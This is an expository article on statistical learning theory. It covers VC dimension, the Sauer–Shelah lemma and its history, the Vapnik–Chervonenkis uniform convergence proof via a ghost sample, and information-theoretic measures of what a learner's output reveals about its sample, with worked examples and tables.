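# VC Dimension, Uniform Convergence and the Information a Learning Algorithm Reveals About Its Sample

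## Learning from a sample: the setting and the terms

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule fitted to a limited number of examples will also work on new ones. Its best-known quantity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, which measures how rich a collection of yes/no rules is. It grew out of work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis announced in 1968 and published in full in 1971. When the dimension is finite, a large enough sample brings the observed error rate of every rule in the collection close to its true error rate, a property called uniform convergence. A newer line of research uses information theory to study how much an algorithm's choice of rule reveals about the examples it was given. Both lines of research start from the same definitions.

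### Samples, errors and hypothesis classes

In binary classification, each input x comes from a set called the domain and has a label y that is 0 or 1. For example, x might be the concentration of a protein in a patient's blood, with y = 1 if the patient has a certain disease. An unknown probability distribution D generates the pairs (x, y). A learning algorithm receives a sample S of n pairs, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each drawn independently from D. This setup assumes that the draws are independent and that D stays the same, and the second assumption fails if a hospital's mix of patients changes from one year to the next.

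A classifier is a function h that maps each input to 0 or 1. The 0-1 loss charges it 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and averaging that loss in two different ways gives two error rates:

- true error: L(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y], for a fresh pair (x, y) from D
- empirical error: L̂(h) = (number of sample pairs with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

We can compute the empirical error from the sample, but not the true error, because D is unknown. An algorithm generalises when the two errors are close for the classifier it outputs.

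Choosing the classifier with the lowest empirical error can fail badly if there is no restriction on which classifiers are allowed. Suppose the inputs are spread continuously over an interval, so that no value ever repeats, and an input has label 1 with probability one half. A memorising algorithm outputs a classifier that answers 1 at exactly those sampled inputs that had label 1, and 0 everywhere else. This classifier has an empirical error of 0, but it almost always answers 0 on fresh inputs, so its true error is one half.

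The standard remedy is to choose a hypothesis class ℋ before seeing any data. ℋ is a set of classifiers that encodes some prior idea of what a good rule looks like. An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is an algorithm that always outputs a member of ℋ with the lowest empirical error.

The setting is realizable if some member of ℋ has true error 0, and agnostic if we don't assume this. In the agnostic setting, the sensible benchmark is the best member of ℋ. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, call an algorithm proper if its output belongs to ℋ, and consistent if its output makes no mistakes on any realizable sample, meaning one that some member of ℋ fits perfectly. An improper algorithm may output any classifier. On realizable samples, an algorithm is proper and consistent exactly when it is an ERM. The memorising algorithm is also consistent, but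 it is improper for most classes of interest.

### Threshold classifiers and ties

Threshold classifiers on the real line are the simplest class worth studying. For each real number t, the classifier hₜ outputs 1 exactly when x ≥ t. In the blood-test example, a doctor who diagnoses the disease whenever the reading reaches some cut-off is using a threshold classifier, and learning means choosing the cut-off.

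In a sample of five labelled points, the inputs 1, 2 and 4 have label 0, and the inputs 7 and 9 have label 1. As the threshold t moves from left to right, the number of mistakes changes only when t passes one of the points.

| Position of t | Inputs that hₜ mislabels | Empirical error |
|---|---|---|
| t ≤ 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 3/5 |
| 1 < t ≤ 2 | 2, 4 | 2/5 |
| 2 < t ≤ 4 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 4 < t ≤ 7 | none | 0 |
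| 7 < t ≤ 9 | 7 | 1/5 |
| t > 9 | 7, 9 | 2/5 |

Every t in the gap between the last 0 and the first 1 (4 < t ≤ 7) is a minimiser. These infinitely many cut-offs all have the same error on the sample, but they label some fresh inputs differently. If the labels come from a cut-off at 5, then t = 5.5 mislabels inputs between 5 and 5.5, while t = 7 mislabels everything from 5 up to 7.

Thresholds still tie when the labels are noisy. If the label of the input 2 changes from 0 to 1, every threshold makes at least one mistake. Any t between 1 and 2 makes exactly one, on the input 4, and so does any t between 4 and 7, on the input 2.

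So "ERM" names a family of algorithms. One member outputs the midpoint of the gap, 5.5 in the original example, and another outputs the smallest input with label 1, which is 7. Bassily and colleagues study a randomised member that, for a finite class, picks uniformly among all the hypotheses consistent with the sample. The definition of ERM permits any tie-breaking rule, including one that depends on parts of the sample irrelevant to the classification. A theorem about "ERM" may therefore hold for every member of the family or only for some well-behaved one, so it is worth checking which.

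### Why a classifier fixed in advance is easy to assess

Suppose that somebody names a classifier h before seeing the sample. Its losses on the n examples are then independent random variables, each equal to 1 with probability L(h) and to 0 otherwise, as if one were tossing a biased coin n times to estimate the bias. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 bounds the chance of a misleading estimate. For every ε > 0,

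P[ |L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2e⁻⁵, about 0.013. With probability at least 95%, the empirical error on 1,000 examples is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true error. Halving that margin takes four times as many examples. The bound holds for every distribution D and every h, however complicated, as long as h is chosen before the sample is drawn.

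The argument fails if the classifier is chosen after looking at the sample, because the classifier then depends on all n examples at once and its losses on them are no longer independent tosses of one coin. For a fixed classifier and n = 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of a gap of one half between the two errors at no more than about 10⁻²¹⁷, but the memorising algorithm produces that gap every time.

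Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates the problem by comparing classifiers to archers and their predictions on the sample to trial shots. Each archer shoots once, and the one with the best shot goes to a competition. Any given poor archer is unlikely to hit the bull's-eye, but if enough poor archers take part, one of them probably will, and that archer gets the place.

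For example, suppose the labels of ten examples are fair coin tosses, so every classifier has a true error of one half. A classifier chosen in advance gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024. If 1,024 classifiers make their predictions by independent coin tosses, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 63%. With 10,000 classifiers, it is above 99.9%. An ERM that finds such a classifier will report an empirical error of 0, although the classifier's true error is still one half.

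Data analysts meet the same problem outside learning theory. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues observe in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that existing methods for guaranteeing valid inferences assume a procedure selected before anyone examines the data, but in practice analysts propose new hypotheses after seeing earlier results. One solution is to set aside a second sample and use it only once, after choosing the classifier. The classifier is then fixed before the second sample is used, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again.

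Without a second sample, a guarantee must cover every classifier the algorithm might have chosen. Counting the classifiers is too crude, because there are infinitely many thresholds but many of them are nearly identical. For example, h₅.₁ and h₅.₂ disagree only on inputs from 5.1 up to 5.2, so if a sample makes the error of one look too low, it nearly always does the same for the other. Seldin makes the same point about the archers. The richness of the set matters more than its size, since similar rules tend to do well by chance on the same samples.

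### Entropy and mutual information

Saying how much an output reveals requires a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a discrete random quantity Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values y and p(y) is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the entropy is roughly the average number of binary digits that one needs to record Y. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits. A quantity with k possible values has entropy at most log k, with equality when all values are equally likely.

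Learning the value of another quantity Z may reduce the uncertainty about Y. Write H(Y|Z) for the entropy of Y that remains, on average, once Z is known. The mutual information between Y and Z is the reduction:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = H(Y) + H(Z) − H(Y, Z).

If Y is the roll of the eight-sided die and Z is the answer to "is it even?", then four equally likely values remain once Z is known, so H(Y|Z) is 2 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric and never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent. For continuous quantities, it is the average logarithm of the ratio of the joint density to the product of the separate densities, and it can be infinite.

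Two rules do most of the work in proofs. The chain rule splits the information in a pair into steps. For entropy it reads H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X), and for mutual information

I(X, Y; Z) = I(X; Z) + I(Y; Z|X),

where the last term is the information that Y adds about Z for someone who already knows X. Let X and Y be two fair coins, and let Z record whether they match. Then X alone says nothing about Z, Y settles the matter once X is known, and the sum is 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

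The data-processing inequality is the rule that if someone computes Z from Y, perhaps with extra randomness but without another look at X, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Passing on only whether the die roll was even cuts the information about the roll from 3 bits to 1, and nothing the recipient does with that answer can restore the other 2 bits. Likewise, rounding a learned threshold to the nearest whole number can never increase what it reveals about the sample.

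Bassily and colleagues measure information in bits, while Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, use natural logarithms, which give nats. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so the roll of the eight-sided die carries about 2.08 nats. From here on, theorems are in nats and worked examples are in bits.

### Two questions about the chosen classifier

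A(S) denotes the classifier that an algorithm A outputs on the sample S. One can ask whether its empirical error L̂(A(S)) is close to L(A(S)), and what A(S) reveals about S to someone who sees only the classifier. Bassily and colleagues measure the latter by the mutual information I(A(S); S) and note the link to privacy, since the sample may hold sensitive records. *Generalization Bounds*, by Hellstrom, Durisi and colleagues, surveys later research on such measures.

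How much an algorithm's output reveals about its sample and how well its empirical error estimates its true error are separate questions, although they are easy to confuse because the answers go together in extreme cases. An algorithm that ignores its sample and always outputs the same classifier reveals nothing, and by Hoeffding's inequality its empirical error is close to its true error with high probability when the sample is large. The memorising algorithm's output lists every sampled input with label 1, and its empirical error is useless as an estimate of its true error.

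For thresholds, an algorithm's empirical error can be reliable even when its output reveals a lot about the sample. One ERM outputs the smallest input with label 1. In the blood-test example, this is one patient's exact reading, and for continuous readings the mutual information between the output and the sample is infinite. The ERM's empirical error is still reliable on a large sample, because uniform convergence applies to all thresholds at once, including whichever one the algorithm picks. Steinke and Zakynthinou remark that uniform convergence "makes no reference to the algorithm". The information in the output, however, depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. They point out that a pathological ERM could encode superfluous facts about its input in its choice among several minimisers.

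## The VC dimension and the number of labellings

In the earlier example with five inputs, the infinitely many thresholds produce only six of the 2⁵ = 32 possible labellings. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class produces every labelling. As sets grow beyond that size, the class soon produces only a small fraction of the possible labellings, by a combinatorial result called the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

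### Shattering

Let U = {u₁, …, uₘ} be a set of m different inputs. Each classifier h in ℋ gives U a labelling, which is the list (h(u₁), …, h(uₘ)) of zeros and ones. Let ℋ(U) be the set of all labellings that classifiers in ℋ give to U. The class ℋ shatters U if ℋ(U) contains all 2ᵐ possible labellings.

The VC dimension d of ℋ is the size of the largest set that ℋ shatters. If ℋ shatters sets of arbitrarily large size, its VC dimension is infinite. The definition does not depend on the distribution D or on any observed labels.

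If ℋ shatters a set of inputs, knowing some of their labels rules out nothing about the others, because for each way of labelling the rest, ℋ has a member that fits both those labels and the known ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) summarise this in *Understanding Machine Learning*: "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless."

A class has VC dimension d if it shatters some set of d inputs and no set of d + 1 inputs. A proof that the dimension equals d therefore has two parts. For the lower bound, it is enough to find one set of size d that the class shatters, even if it fails to shatter others of that size. The upper bound needs an argument that covers every set of size d + 1. Larger sets need no separate check, since a class that shatters a set also shatters all of its subsets.

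### Thresholds, intervals and rectangles

Thresholds have VC dimension 1. A single input u gets the label 1 from any threshold t ≤ u and the label 0 from any t > u, so the class shatters {u}. For two inputs u < v, no threshold produces the labelling (1, 0), because hₜ(u) = 1 means t ≤ u < v, and so hₜ(v) = 1.

An interval classifier outputs 1 on an interval [a, b] and 0 outside it. The intervals [1, 2], [1, 1.5], [1.5, 2] and [3, 4] label the inputs 1 and 2 as (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the class shatters {1, 2}. For any three points, an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, which rules out the labelling (1, 0, 1). The class therefore shatters no set of three points, and its VC dimension is 2.

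A similar argument works for rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes. The class shatters the four points (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), since the smallest rectangle around any subset of them leaves out the rest. It shatters no set of five points, because a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point make up at most four of the five, and every rectangle that contains them also contains the rest. The VC dimension is therefore 4.

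### Halfspaces

A halfspace classifier on k-dimensional space has a vector of weights w and an offset b, and outputs 1 exactly when w·x + b ≥ 0. In the plane, it outputs 1 on one side of a straight line. The VC dimension of this class is k + 1.

For the lower bound, take the origin and the k unit vectors e₁, …, eₖ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. To get any desired labels y₀ at the origin and yᵢ at eᵢ, set b = y₀ − 1/2 and wᵢ = yᵢ − y₀. Then w·x + b equals y₀ − 1/2 at the origin and yᵢ − 1/2 at eᵢ. Each value is positive when the desired label is 1 and negative when it is 0, so the class shatters these k + 1 points.

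The upper bound uses Radon's theorem: one can split any k + 2 points in k-dimensional space into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. (The convex hull of a group is the set of all weighted averages of its points.) To prove this, look for numbers λ₁, …, λₖ₊₂, not all zero, with

Σ λᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σ λᵢ = 0.

The first condition is k equations, one per coordinate, and the second adds one more. A system of k + 1 such equations in k + 2 unknowns always has a nonzero solution. Put the points with λᵢ > 0 in group P and all the others in group N, and let Λ be the sum of the positive λᵢ. The negative ones sum to −Λ. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by Λ gives

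z = Σ over P of (λᵢ/Λ)xᵢ = Σ over N of (−λᵢ/Λ)xᵢ,

so the point z is a weighted average of each group.

Suppose that some halfspace classifier labels every point of P with 1 and every point of N with 0. Then w·x + b is at least 0 at every point of P, and therefore at z. But it is negative at every point of N, and therefore also at z, which is a contradiction. So every set of k + 2 points has at least one labelling that no halfspace classifier produces.

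For any four points in the plane, either they form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, or one of them lies in the triangle (possibly a flat one) spanned by the other three. In the first case, a line can't separate the endpoints of one diagonal from those of the other. In the second, a line can't separate the inner point from all three corners.

For the VC dimension to be at least d, only one set of d points has to be shattered. In the plane, for example, no halfspace gives three collinear points, taken in order, the labelling (1, 0, 1). The VC dimension of halfspaces is still 3, because the corners of any non-degenerate triangle can be given all eight labellings.

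### Neither the number of classifiers nor the number of parameters

A finite class can shatter m inputs only if it has at least 2ᵐ members, so its VC dimension is at most log₂ of its size. The VC dimension can be much lower than this bound, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show with thresholds on the domain {1, …, k}. For a million thresholds, at t = 1, 2, …, 1,000,000, the bound is about 20, but the VC dimension is 1.

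In the examples so far, the dimension equals the number of real parameters that describe a classifier: one for a threshold, two for an interval, four for a rectangle, and k + 1 for a halfspace. This pattern is common but does not always hold. The number of parameters can trivially exceed the dimension, since writing a threshold as t = a + b uses two parameters without changing the class.

It can also fail dramatically in the other direction. For a real number θ, let the classifier s_θ answer 1 exactly when sin(θx) > 0. The class of all s_θ has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. To see this, take the d inputs 2, 4, 8, …, 2ᵈ and any desired labels y₁, …, y_d. Let bᵢ = 1 − yᵢ, let β be the number that has the binary expansion 0.b₁b₂…b_d1, and set θ = πβ. At the input x = 2ⁱ,

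θx = 2π · 2ⁱ⁻¹β.

Multiplying β by 2ⁱ⁻¹ moves the binary point i − 1 places to the right. The digits now in front of the point add only whole turns, which don't change the sine, so the sine depends only on the remaining fraction 0.bᵢbᵢ₊₁…b_d1. If yᵢ = 1, then bᵢ = 0, the fraction lies strictly between 0 and 1/2, and the sine is positive. If yᵢ = 0, then bᵢ = 1, the fraction lies strictly between 1/2 and 1, and the sine is negative.

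For the inputs 2, 4 and 8 and the labels (1, 0, 1), the recipe gives β = 0.0101 in binary, or 5/16. The three angles are 5π/8, 5π/4 and 5π/2, and their sines are positive, negative and positive, which matches the labels. In effect, the digits of the single real number θ can encode a list of labels of any length.

Even this class does not shatter every small set. For example, it can't give the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels (1, 1, 0, 1). The first two labels require θ to lie between 0 and π/2, up to multiples of 2π. The third requires θ to be at least π/3, but sin(4θ) is then negative, so the fourth label can't be 1. An infinite VC dimension means that some set of every size is shattered, and for this class the inputs in that set must be suitably spaced.

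### The growth function

The VC dimension marks the size at which a class stops producing all labellings. To follow what happens after that, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, use the growth function, which is the largest number of labellings that the class gives to any m inputs:

τ(m) = max |ℋ(U)| over all sets U of m inputs.

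It is never more than 2ᵐ, and the VC dimension is the largest m for which τ(m) = 2ᵐ.

Thresholds have τ(m) = m + 1, because the labelling depends only on where t falls among the m inputs. Intervals have τ(m) = m(m + 1)/2 + 1, because an interval picks out either a run of consecutive inputs or none. Vapnik and Chervonenkis consider classifiers that output 1 on an arbitrary open subset of the segment from 0 to 1. These have τ(m) = 2ᵐ for every m, because small open intervals around the inputs to be labelled 1 can produce any labelling.

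Their remaining example counts the labellings produced by halfspaces of the form w·x ≥ 1 as regions in space. Each input x divides the space of possible vectors w along the hyperplane w·x = 1, and all the vectors inside one region label the m inputs in the same way. The growth function is therefore the largest number of regions into which m hyperplanes can divide k-dimensional space. For example, three lines divide the plane into at most 7 regions, so this class can give three points in the plane at most 7 of the 8 possible labellings.

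### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

If ℋ has VC dimension d, then on every set of d + 1 inputs it fails to produce at least one of the 2ᵈ⁺¹ possible labellings. This is a weak restriction on any single set of that size, but a much larger set contains many subsets of d + 1 inputs, and the restrictions on all of them together rule out most of its labellings.

**Lemma (Sauer–Shelah).** If ℋ has VC dimension d, then for every m

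τ(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of m, and is 0 when i > m.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove it by proving the stronger statement that any nonempty set F of labellings of m inputs shatters at least |F| subsets of those inputs. F shatters a subset B if every labelling of B is part of some labelling in F. The empty subset has only one labelling, so F always shatters it.

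The proof is by induction on m. For m = 1, either F contains one labelling and shatters the empty set, or it contains both and shatters {u₁} as well. For larger m, assume the statement for m − 1 inputs, and erase the label of u₁ from every member of F. Let G be the set of different labellings of u₂, …, uₘ that remain, and let G₂ be the set of those that came from two members of F, one with u₁ labelled 0 and one with u₁ labelled 1. Then |F| = |G| + |G₂|.

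By assumption, G shatters at least |G| subsets of {u₂, …, uₘ}, and F shatters all of them too. Likewise, G₂ shatters at least |G₂| subsets (if G₂ is empty, there is nothing to prove). For each such subset B, F shatters B ∪ {u₁}, because every labelling of B occurs in G₂ and each member of G₂ extends to F with either label for u₁. Only these enlarged sets contain u₁, so no set is counted twice. F therefore shatters at least |G| + |G₂| = |F| subsets.

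To get the lemma, let F be ℋ(U) for a set U of m inputs. Since ℋ has VC dimension d, it shatters no subset of U with more than d members. The number of subsets of U with at most d members is the sum in the lemma, so ℋ(U) can't be larger than this sum.

Thresholds on three inputs, for example, produce the labellings 000, 001, 011 and 111. Erasing the first label leaves G = {00, 01, 11}. Only 11 arises twice, from 011 and 111, so |F| = 3 + 1 = 4. There are also four shattered subsets, the empty set and the three single inputs.

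No general bound that depends only on d and m can be smaller. The sum is 1 + m for thresholds and 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 for intervals, which match the growth functions above. Some classes stay below the bound. For example, halfspaces in the plane have dimension 3 and give four points at most 14 labellings, while the lemma allows 15.

### From exponential to polynomial growth

Later calculations use a rounder form of the bound, which UCSD's *MATH 281C*, a set of lecture notes on mathematical statistics, states for all m ≥ d, with d at least 1:

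C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)ᵈ,

where e ≈ 2.718. To derive it, multiply each term C(m, i) on the left by (m/d)ᵈ⁻ⁱ, which is at least 1. Taking out the factor (m/d)ᵈ and extending the sum to i = m, we get at most

(m/d)ᵈ Σ C(m, i)(d/m)ⁱ = (m/d)ᵈ(1 + d/m)ᵐ,

by the binomial theorem. Since 1 + x ≤ eˣ, the last factor is at most eᵈ.

For a class of VC dimension 3, the numbers are as follows.

| Inputs m | All labellings, 2ᵐ | Sum in the lemma | (em/3)³ |
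|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | about 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | about 48 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 176 | about 744 |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 166,751 | about 744,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1.07 × 10³⁰¹ | 166,667,501 | about 744 million |

With four inputs, the class may miss only one labelling. With 100, it can produce only a tiny fraction of the labellings, and from there on, multiplying the number of inputs by ten multiplies the maximum number of labellings by only about a thousand. The rounder form is too large by a factor of about 4.5 in the last two rows, which rarely matters because most applications use only the logarithm. Identifying one of 166,667,501 labellings takes about 27.3 bits, whereas an unrestricted labelling of 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 bits. Both the proof of uniform convergence and the bounds on what a well-behaved ERM reveals depend on this gap.

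Either d is infinite and τ(m) = 2ᵐ for every m, or d is finite and the lemma bounds τ(m) by a polynomial of degree d. So no class has a growth function like 2 to the power √m, which grows faster than every polynomial but more slowly than 2ᵐ.

### Where the lemma came from

Several people arrived at the result within a few years, for different reasons. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of their results in July 1966 and announced them in 1968 in a three-page note in the proceedings of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) recounts that the note states the combinatorial theorem without a proof, most likely for lack of space. The note mentions the construction of learning algorithms as a motive but does not explicitly define the VC dimension.

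Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave the proof in their 1971 paper, with a slightly weaker bound. They showed that the growth function is either 2ᵐ for all m or at most mⁿ + 1, where n is the smallest sample size at which the class fails to produce all labellings. In today's notation n is d + 1, so the exponent is one too high. For d = 3 and m = 100, their formula gives 100,000,001 instead of 166,751.

Norbert Sauer published the optimal bound in 1972. He told Bottou that Paul Erdős had raised the question on a visit to Calgary, but Sauer no longer remembered the context. Bottou suspects that the 1968 note had reached mathematicians around Erdős by then, but adds that nobody can know for certain.

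Shelah came to the subject from model theory, a branch of mathematical logic. *A Combinatorial Problem* (Shelah, 1972) states the exact bound in one sentence, credits it to Micha Perles and Shelah, and notes that Sauer proved it later and independently. Sauer told Bottou a story he believed he had heard from a colleague in Israel. In the story, Shelah asked Perles for a proof, Perles found one, both forgot about it, and Shelah then asked Perles to prove it again.

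## Why a finite VC dimension gives uniform convergence

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a classifier fixed in advance, so a guarantee for a learning algorithm has to hold for every classifier in the class at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis derived such a guarantee from the growth function alone.

### The largest gap over the class

For a sample S, let

Δ(S) = sup |L̂(h) − L(h)| over all h in ℋ,

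where sup is the least upper bound, which equals the maximum whenever there is one. The class ℋ has the uniform convergence property if for every ε > 0 and δ > 0 there is a sample size N such that, for every n ≥ N and every distribution D,

P[Δ(S) > ε] ≤ δ.

Here ε is the tolerated gap between a classifier's empirical error and its true error, and δ is the tolerated probability of drawing a sample on which some classifier in the class exceeds that gap. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, every classifier in the class has an empirical error within ten percentage points of its true error on at least 95% of samples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain that "uniform" refers to having one sample size that works for all members of the class and all distributions.

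Uniform convergence is much stronger than requiring a small gap for each classifier separately. Suppose the inputs are spread continuously over an interval and every label is 1, and let ℋ contain every classifier that outputs 1 on some finite set of inputs and 0 elsewhere. Each of these classifiers has a true error of 1. If a classifier is fixed before the sample is drawn, the sample misses its finite set with probability one, so its empirical error is also 1 and its gap is 0. But for every sample, ℋ also contains the classifier that outputs 1 on exactly the sampled inputs. Its empirical error is 0, so Δ(S) = 1 however large the sample is.

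### Adding up the failure probabilities

For a finite class, the union bound is enough: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Adding Hoeffding's bound over all members of ℋ gives

P[Δ(S) > ε] ≤ 2|ℋ| exp(−2nε²),

which is at most δ once n ≥ ln(2|ℋ|/δ) / (2ε²). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a single classifier needs 185 examples and a class of a million thresholds needs 876. Large finite classes are cheap because only the logarithm of their size matters.

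For an infinite class the sum is infinite and the bound is useless. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a practical way around this. A computer stores a threshold as, say, a 64-bit number, so there are at most 2⁶⁴ thresholds, and the formula then requires 2,403 examples. But the answer depends on the number format. With 128 bits it rises to 4,621, because the union bound does not depend on how similar the extra thresholds are to the old ones.

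Thresholds can label n inputs in at most n + 1 ways. Counting these labellings instead of the thresholds is not enough by itself, because two thresholds that label the whole sample identically can still have different true errors, which depend on inputs outside the sample. The proof by Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore begins by eliminating the true error.

### A ghost sample in place of the true error

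Imagine a second sample S′ of n examples, drawn from D independently of S, and let L̂′(h) be the error of h on it. If n ≥ 2/ε², then

P[Δ(S) > ε] ≤ 2 P[ sup |L̂(h) − L̂′(h)| > ε/2 ].

To see why, suppose S is an unlucky sample, so that some classifier has a gap above ε, and let h_S be one such classifier. The choice of h_S depends only on S, so S′ is a fresh test set for h_S, and L̂′(h_S) is an average of n independent losses and has variance at most 1/(4n). By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity differs from its mean by more than t with probability at most its variance divided by t². With t = ε/2, the probability that L̂′(h_S) differs from L(h_S) by more than ε/2 is at most 1/(nε²), which is at most one half.

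So whenever L̂(h_S) is more than ε from the true error, L̂′(h_S) is within ε/2 of it with probability at least one half, and the two empirical errors then differ by more than ε/2. The probability of drawing such an S is therefore at most twice the probability that the two samples' empirical errors differ by more than ε/2 on some hypothesis, which gives the factor of 2.

*Proof of the VC Inequality* (Lin and Abu-Mostafa, 2008) uses Hoeffding's inequality here instead of Chebyshev's, and needs n to be at least about 2.8/ε². Neither condition restricts the final theorem, because for smaller n its bound is above 1 and so holds trivially.

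The second sample exists only in the analysis, so nobody has to collect it. Steinke and Zakynthinou later based their measure of information on the same technique, and they credit Luc Devroye with the name "ghost sample".

### Random swaps

We pair the i-th example of S with the i-th example of S′, which gives n pairs. For each pair, we toss a fair coin and swap the two examples if it lands heads. All 2n examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so the swaps do not change the joint distribution of the two samples. The probability of a large disagreement is therefore the same with or without the swaps.

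This lets us draw the 2n examples first and then toss the coins. If, for every possible set of 2n examples, the coins produce a large disagreement with probability at most p, then the overall probability of a large disagreement is also at most p. From here on, the 2n examples are fixed and only the coins are random.

For a classifier h, let aᵢ be its loss on the first example of pair i minus its loss on the second. This is 1, 0 or −1, and a swap reverses its sign. After the swaps,

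L̂(h) − L̂′(h) = (1/n) Σ σᵢaᵢ,

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If h is wrong on both examples of a pair, or right on both, that pair contributes nothing. The others act like independent coin tosses, which tend to cancel.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis used every permutation of the 2n examples instead of only swaps within pairs. They bounded the resulting probability for a single event with "a simple but long computation" that they left out. The lecture notes *A second look at the theory of generalization* replace that computation with a version of Hoeffding's inequality for drawing without replacement. Both sets of permutations lead to the same constants.

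### Only the labellings of 2n points matter

Two classifiers that label the 2n inputs identically have the same aᵢ in every pair, so they have the same disagreement after every pattern of swaps. We therefore need to consider only one classifier per labelling, which leaves at most τ(2n) classifiers. For thresholds with n = 1,000, this reduces infinitely many classifiers to at most 2,001.

The list of representatives depends on the 2n examples but not on the coins, so every representative can be treated as a classifier chosen before the coins are flipped. This argument needs the ghost sample because, with S alone, no fresh randomness would be left after fixing the inputs.

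### Hoeffding's inequality for each labelling

Hoeffding's inequality also applies to independent quantities that take values in an interval of width w. The average of n such quantities differs from its mean by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²/w²). The terms σᵢaᵢ have mean 0 and lie between −1 and 1, so w = 2. With t = ε/2, each representative has a disagreement above ε/2 with probability at most 2 exp(−nε²/8). The union bound over the representatives multiplies this by τ(2n), and the ghost-sample step multiplies it by 2.

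**Theorem (Vapnik–Chervonenkis).** For every distribution D, every n and every ε > 0,

P[Δ(S) > ε] ≤ 4 τ(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

These are the constants in the 1971 paper, and Lin and Abu-Mostafa obtain the same ones. Solving for the gap gives an equivalent form: with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in ℋ satisfies

|L̂(h) − L(h)| ≤ √( (8/n) · (ln τ(2n) + ln(4/δ)) ).

If the VC dimension d is finite, the Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds τ(2n) by a polynomial of degree d in n. The factor exp(−nε²/8) shrinks faster than any polynomial grows, so the bound tends to 0 for every ε > 0. If d is infinite, τ(2n) = 4ⁿ, which grows far faster than the exponential factor shrinks, so the theorem gives no information.

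The distribution D does not appear in the bound, and the class appears only through its growth function. So the required sample size depends only on ε, δ and d, as *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (2011) notes, subject to a technical measurability condition. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also conclude that, when d is finite, Δ(S) tends to 0 with probability one as the sample grows. This follows from a standard lemma because, for each ε, the bounds for n = 1, 2, 3, … have a finite sum.

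### How loose the bound is for thresholds

For thresholds τ(2n) = 2n + 1, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the theorem requires

4(2n + 1) exp(−n/800) ≤ 0.05.

The smallest n that satisfies this is 11,544. Below about 8,900 examples, the bound on the probability is above 1.

Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved a special case of uniform convergence in 1933. The distribution function of a random number x is F(t) = P[x ≤ t], and its empirical version is the fraction of the sample that lies at or below t. They showed that the largest gap between the two functions tends to 0 with probability one as the sample grows. In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis derived this result as an example of their theorem, which applies because the rays {x ≤ t} have growth function n + 1.

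Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz added a rate in 1956, with an unspecified constant in front. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, found the best constant. For every distribution,

P[ largest gap > ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The same bound holds for the events {x ≥ t}, because they are the complements of rays. It is identical to Hoeffding's bound for one event fixed in advance, so under this guarantee, estimating the probabilities of all these events together takes no more examples than estimating one. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 185 examples are enough, about 1/62 of the number given by the general theorem. The table shows the gap that each result guarantees with 95% probability.

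| Examples n | Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound for thresholds | Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound for the events {x ≥ t} |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.107 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.036 | 0.0043 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 0.0014 |

The comparison slightly favours the older inequality because it treats the mistakes of hₜ as the event {x ≥ t}, which is correct only when every label is 0. For arbitrary labels, one can place all inputs with label 0 on one stretch of a line and all inputs with label 1 on a second stretch to its right, keeping the order within each. The mistakes of hₜ are then the inputs from t upwards on the first stretch and those below t on the second, which together form a single interval. The probability of an interval is a difference between two values of a distribution function, so its gap is at most twice the largest gap for rays. Applying the inequality with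 ε/2 gives 738 examples, still less than a fifteenth of 11,544.

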